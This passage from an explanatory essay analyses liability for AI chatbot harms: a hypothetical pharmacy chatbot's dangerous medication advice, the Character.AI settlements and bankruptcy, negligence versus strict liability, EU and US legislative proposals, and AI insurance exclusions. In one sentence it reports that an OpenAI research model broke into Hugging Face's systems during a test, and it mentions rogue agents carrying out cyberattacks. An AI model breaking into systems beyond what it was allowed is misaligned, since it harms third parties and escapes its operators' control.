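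The mother's lawyers in the pharmacy case could use the same approach, arguing that the chatbot did not check the table or ask the son to confirm the names of the medicines. Critics could object that lawyers can blame almost any harmful sentence on a missing filter, which would leave little protection for ideas. That is a real weakness, but the distinction at least requires the injured person to identify something the company could have built differently.

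The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. ABC 17 News reported that the agreement included Google and the founders, that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The families may have received what they wanted, but other courts still have no decision to consult on whether the app was defective.

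### Choosing between fault and strict liability

Strict liability can give a company a weaker reason to be careful than negligence does. Suppose a fraction *q* of injured people win compensation from a careless chain. Under negligence, the pharmacist's review frees the chain from all liability, so the review saves the chain *q* × 200,000 euros. The review costs 120,000 euros, so it is worth paying for if *q* is above 60 per cent. Under strict liability, the chain is still liable to the person injured despite the review, so the review saves only *q* × 150,000 euros and is worth paying for only if *q* is above 80 per cent.

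But *q* should be higher under strict liability, because the injured person does not have to prove what the company should have done. If half of injured people could prove negligence and nine in ten could prove a defect, only strict liability would make the review worthwhile. The directive's rules on evidence therefore affect safety as well as compensation. If most families never connect the bleeding with the chatbot, neither negligence nor strict liability will make the chain careful.

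The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also makes companies consider how much of a risky activity to do. A chain that has met its duty of care can ignore the remaining injuries. If it had to pay for them, it might decide that questions about blood thinners should be handled at the counter. It would also have a reason to look for improvements that no court knows about.

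The main argument for fault is that strict liability can also discourage useful activities. The judges in *Winter* accepted some loss of innovation in physical products but not in ideas, and a language model has features of both. A developer that had to pay for every harmful mistake might stop its model from answering medical questions, including those it answers better than people do. The case for strict liability is strongest when a company could have tested a tool it offers for a specific dangerous task and the tool physically injures someone. The pharmacy chatbot meets all these conditions. Fault is a more sensible basis for claims about rumours, bad investments and general conversation, provided courts can get the company's records.

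### Proposals for new laws

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. It could have helped people whose losses the new product rules do not cover.

The European Parliament's centrist parties disagreed in an October 2026 debate about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that those demanding more regulation were living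 on another planet.

The split does not entirely follow party lines. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the policy researcher Risto Uuk names Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

Kokalari has a point that new rules would add to the AI Act, which companies are still learning to follow and which does not yet fully apply. But the Act mainly requires companies to take precautions and lets authorities fine them, and fines do not compensate anyone. The product directive fills much of that gap for injured people but very little of it for businesses. It would not have covered the damage when OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, because the victim was a company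 and the model was not yet on the market. Supporters of a new law would do better to concentrate on such cases than on Van Sparrentak's charger, which the directive already covers.

Several US senators from both parties want to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would go much further than anything in the European proposals and would be hard to justify for a careful company whose model did something nobody could foresee.

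A New Jersey bill, A5607, is closer to the pharmacy case. It would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that an Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026 and sent it to the appropriations committee. EPIC, a privacy organisation, helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on. The bill would settle, in New Jersey only, whether a chatbot is a product, a question courts have struggled with. Judges would still have to decide what makes a chatbot defective and how far the Constitution protects its output.

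### When the company cannot pay

A plaintiff who wins a case recovers little if the company has no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than 50 million dollars of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

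The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August. The court papers Bot Mutiny saw did not explain how the bankruptcy would affect the lawsuits.

Law360 reported that the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. If the sale raised only that much and all creditors shared it in proportion to their claims, creditors owed $50 million would receive 40 cents on the dollar. Lawyers and secured lenders usually get paid first, so an injured person could receive much less. American bankruptcy law also often lets a buyer take over a business without its old liabilities.

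Claimants are therefore better off with several defendants than with one. Garcia had sued Google as well as the much smaller Character.AI. Under the European directive, the mother could claim the full amount from the developer if the pharmacy chain went bankrupt, provided the developer's model was defective. Article 8 also allows, but does not require, member states to set up funds for people who cannot collect from anyone.

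A company with few assets also has less reason to be careful. Suppose the chain put its chatbot in a subsidiary with only 100,000 euros in assets. Without a review, the chatbot would cause 200,000 euros of injuries a year, but the subsidiary could pay at most half of that, so spending 120,000 euros on a pharmacist would make no financial sense. The directive makes it harder to avoid liability this way, because the chain would still count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the chatbot.

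Insurance can solve the problem if companies can buy it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A pharmacy chain's liability policy could therefore cover a customer's injury from a fall in the store but exclude an injury caused by following its chatbot's advice.

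Insurers have good reason to be nervous if 20 pharmacy chains all use the same model, because one faulty update can harm customers at every chain. Ordinary accidents at the chains are mostly unrelated, so a bad year at one tends to coincide with normal years at the others. Without reviews, the 20 chains would normally cause injuries costing 4 million euros a year in total. An update that made dangerous answers ten times as common, and that nobody noticed for a year, would raise this to 40 million.

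Many countries require car insurance because some drivers cannot pay for the harm they cause. Lawmakers could also require insurance for chatbots that give medical advice, and insurers would then have a reason to ask for test results before setting a price. The directive does not require this, though the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.
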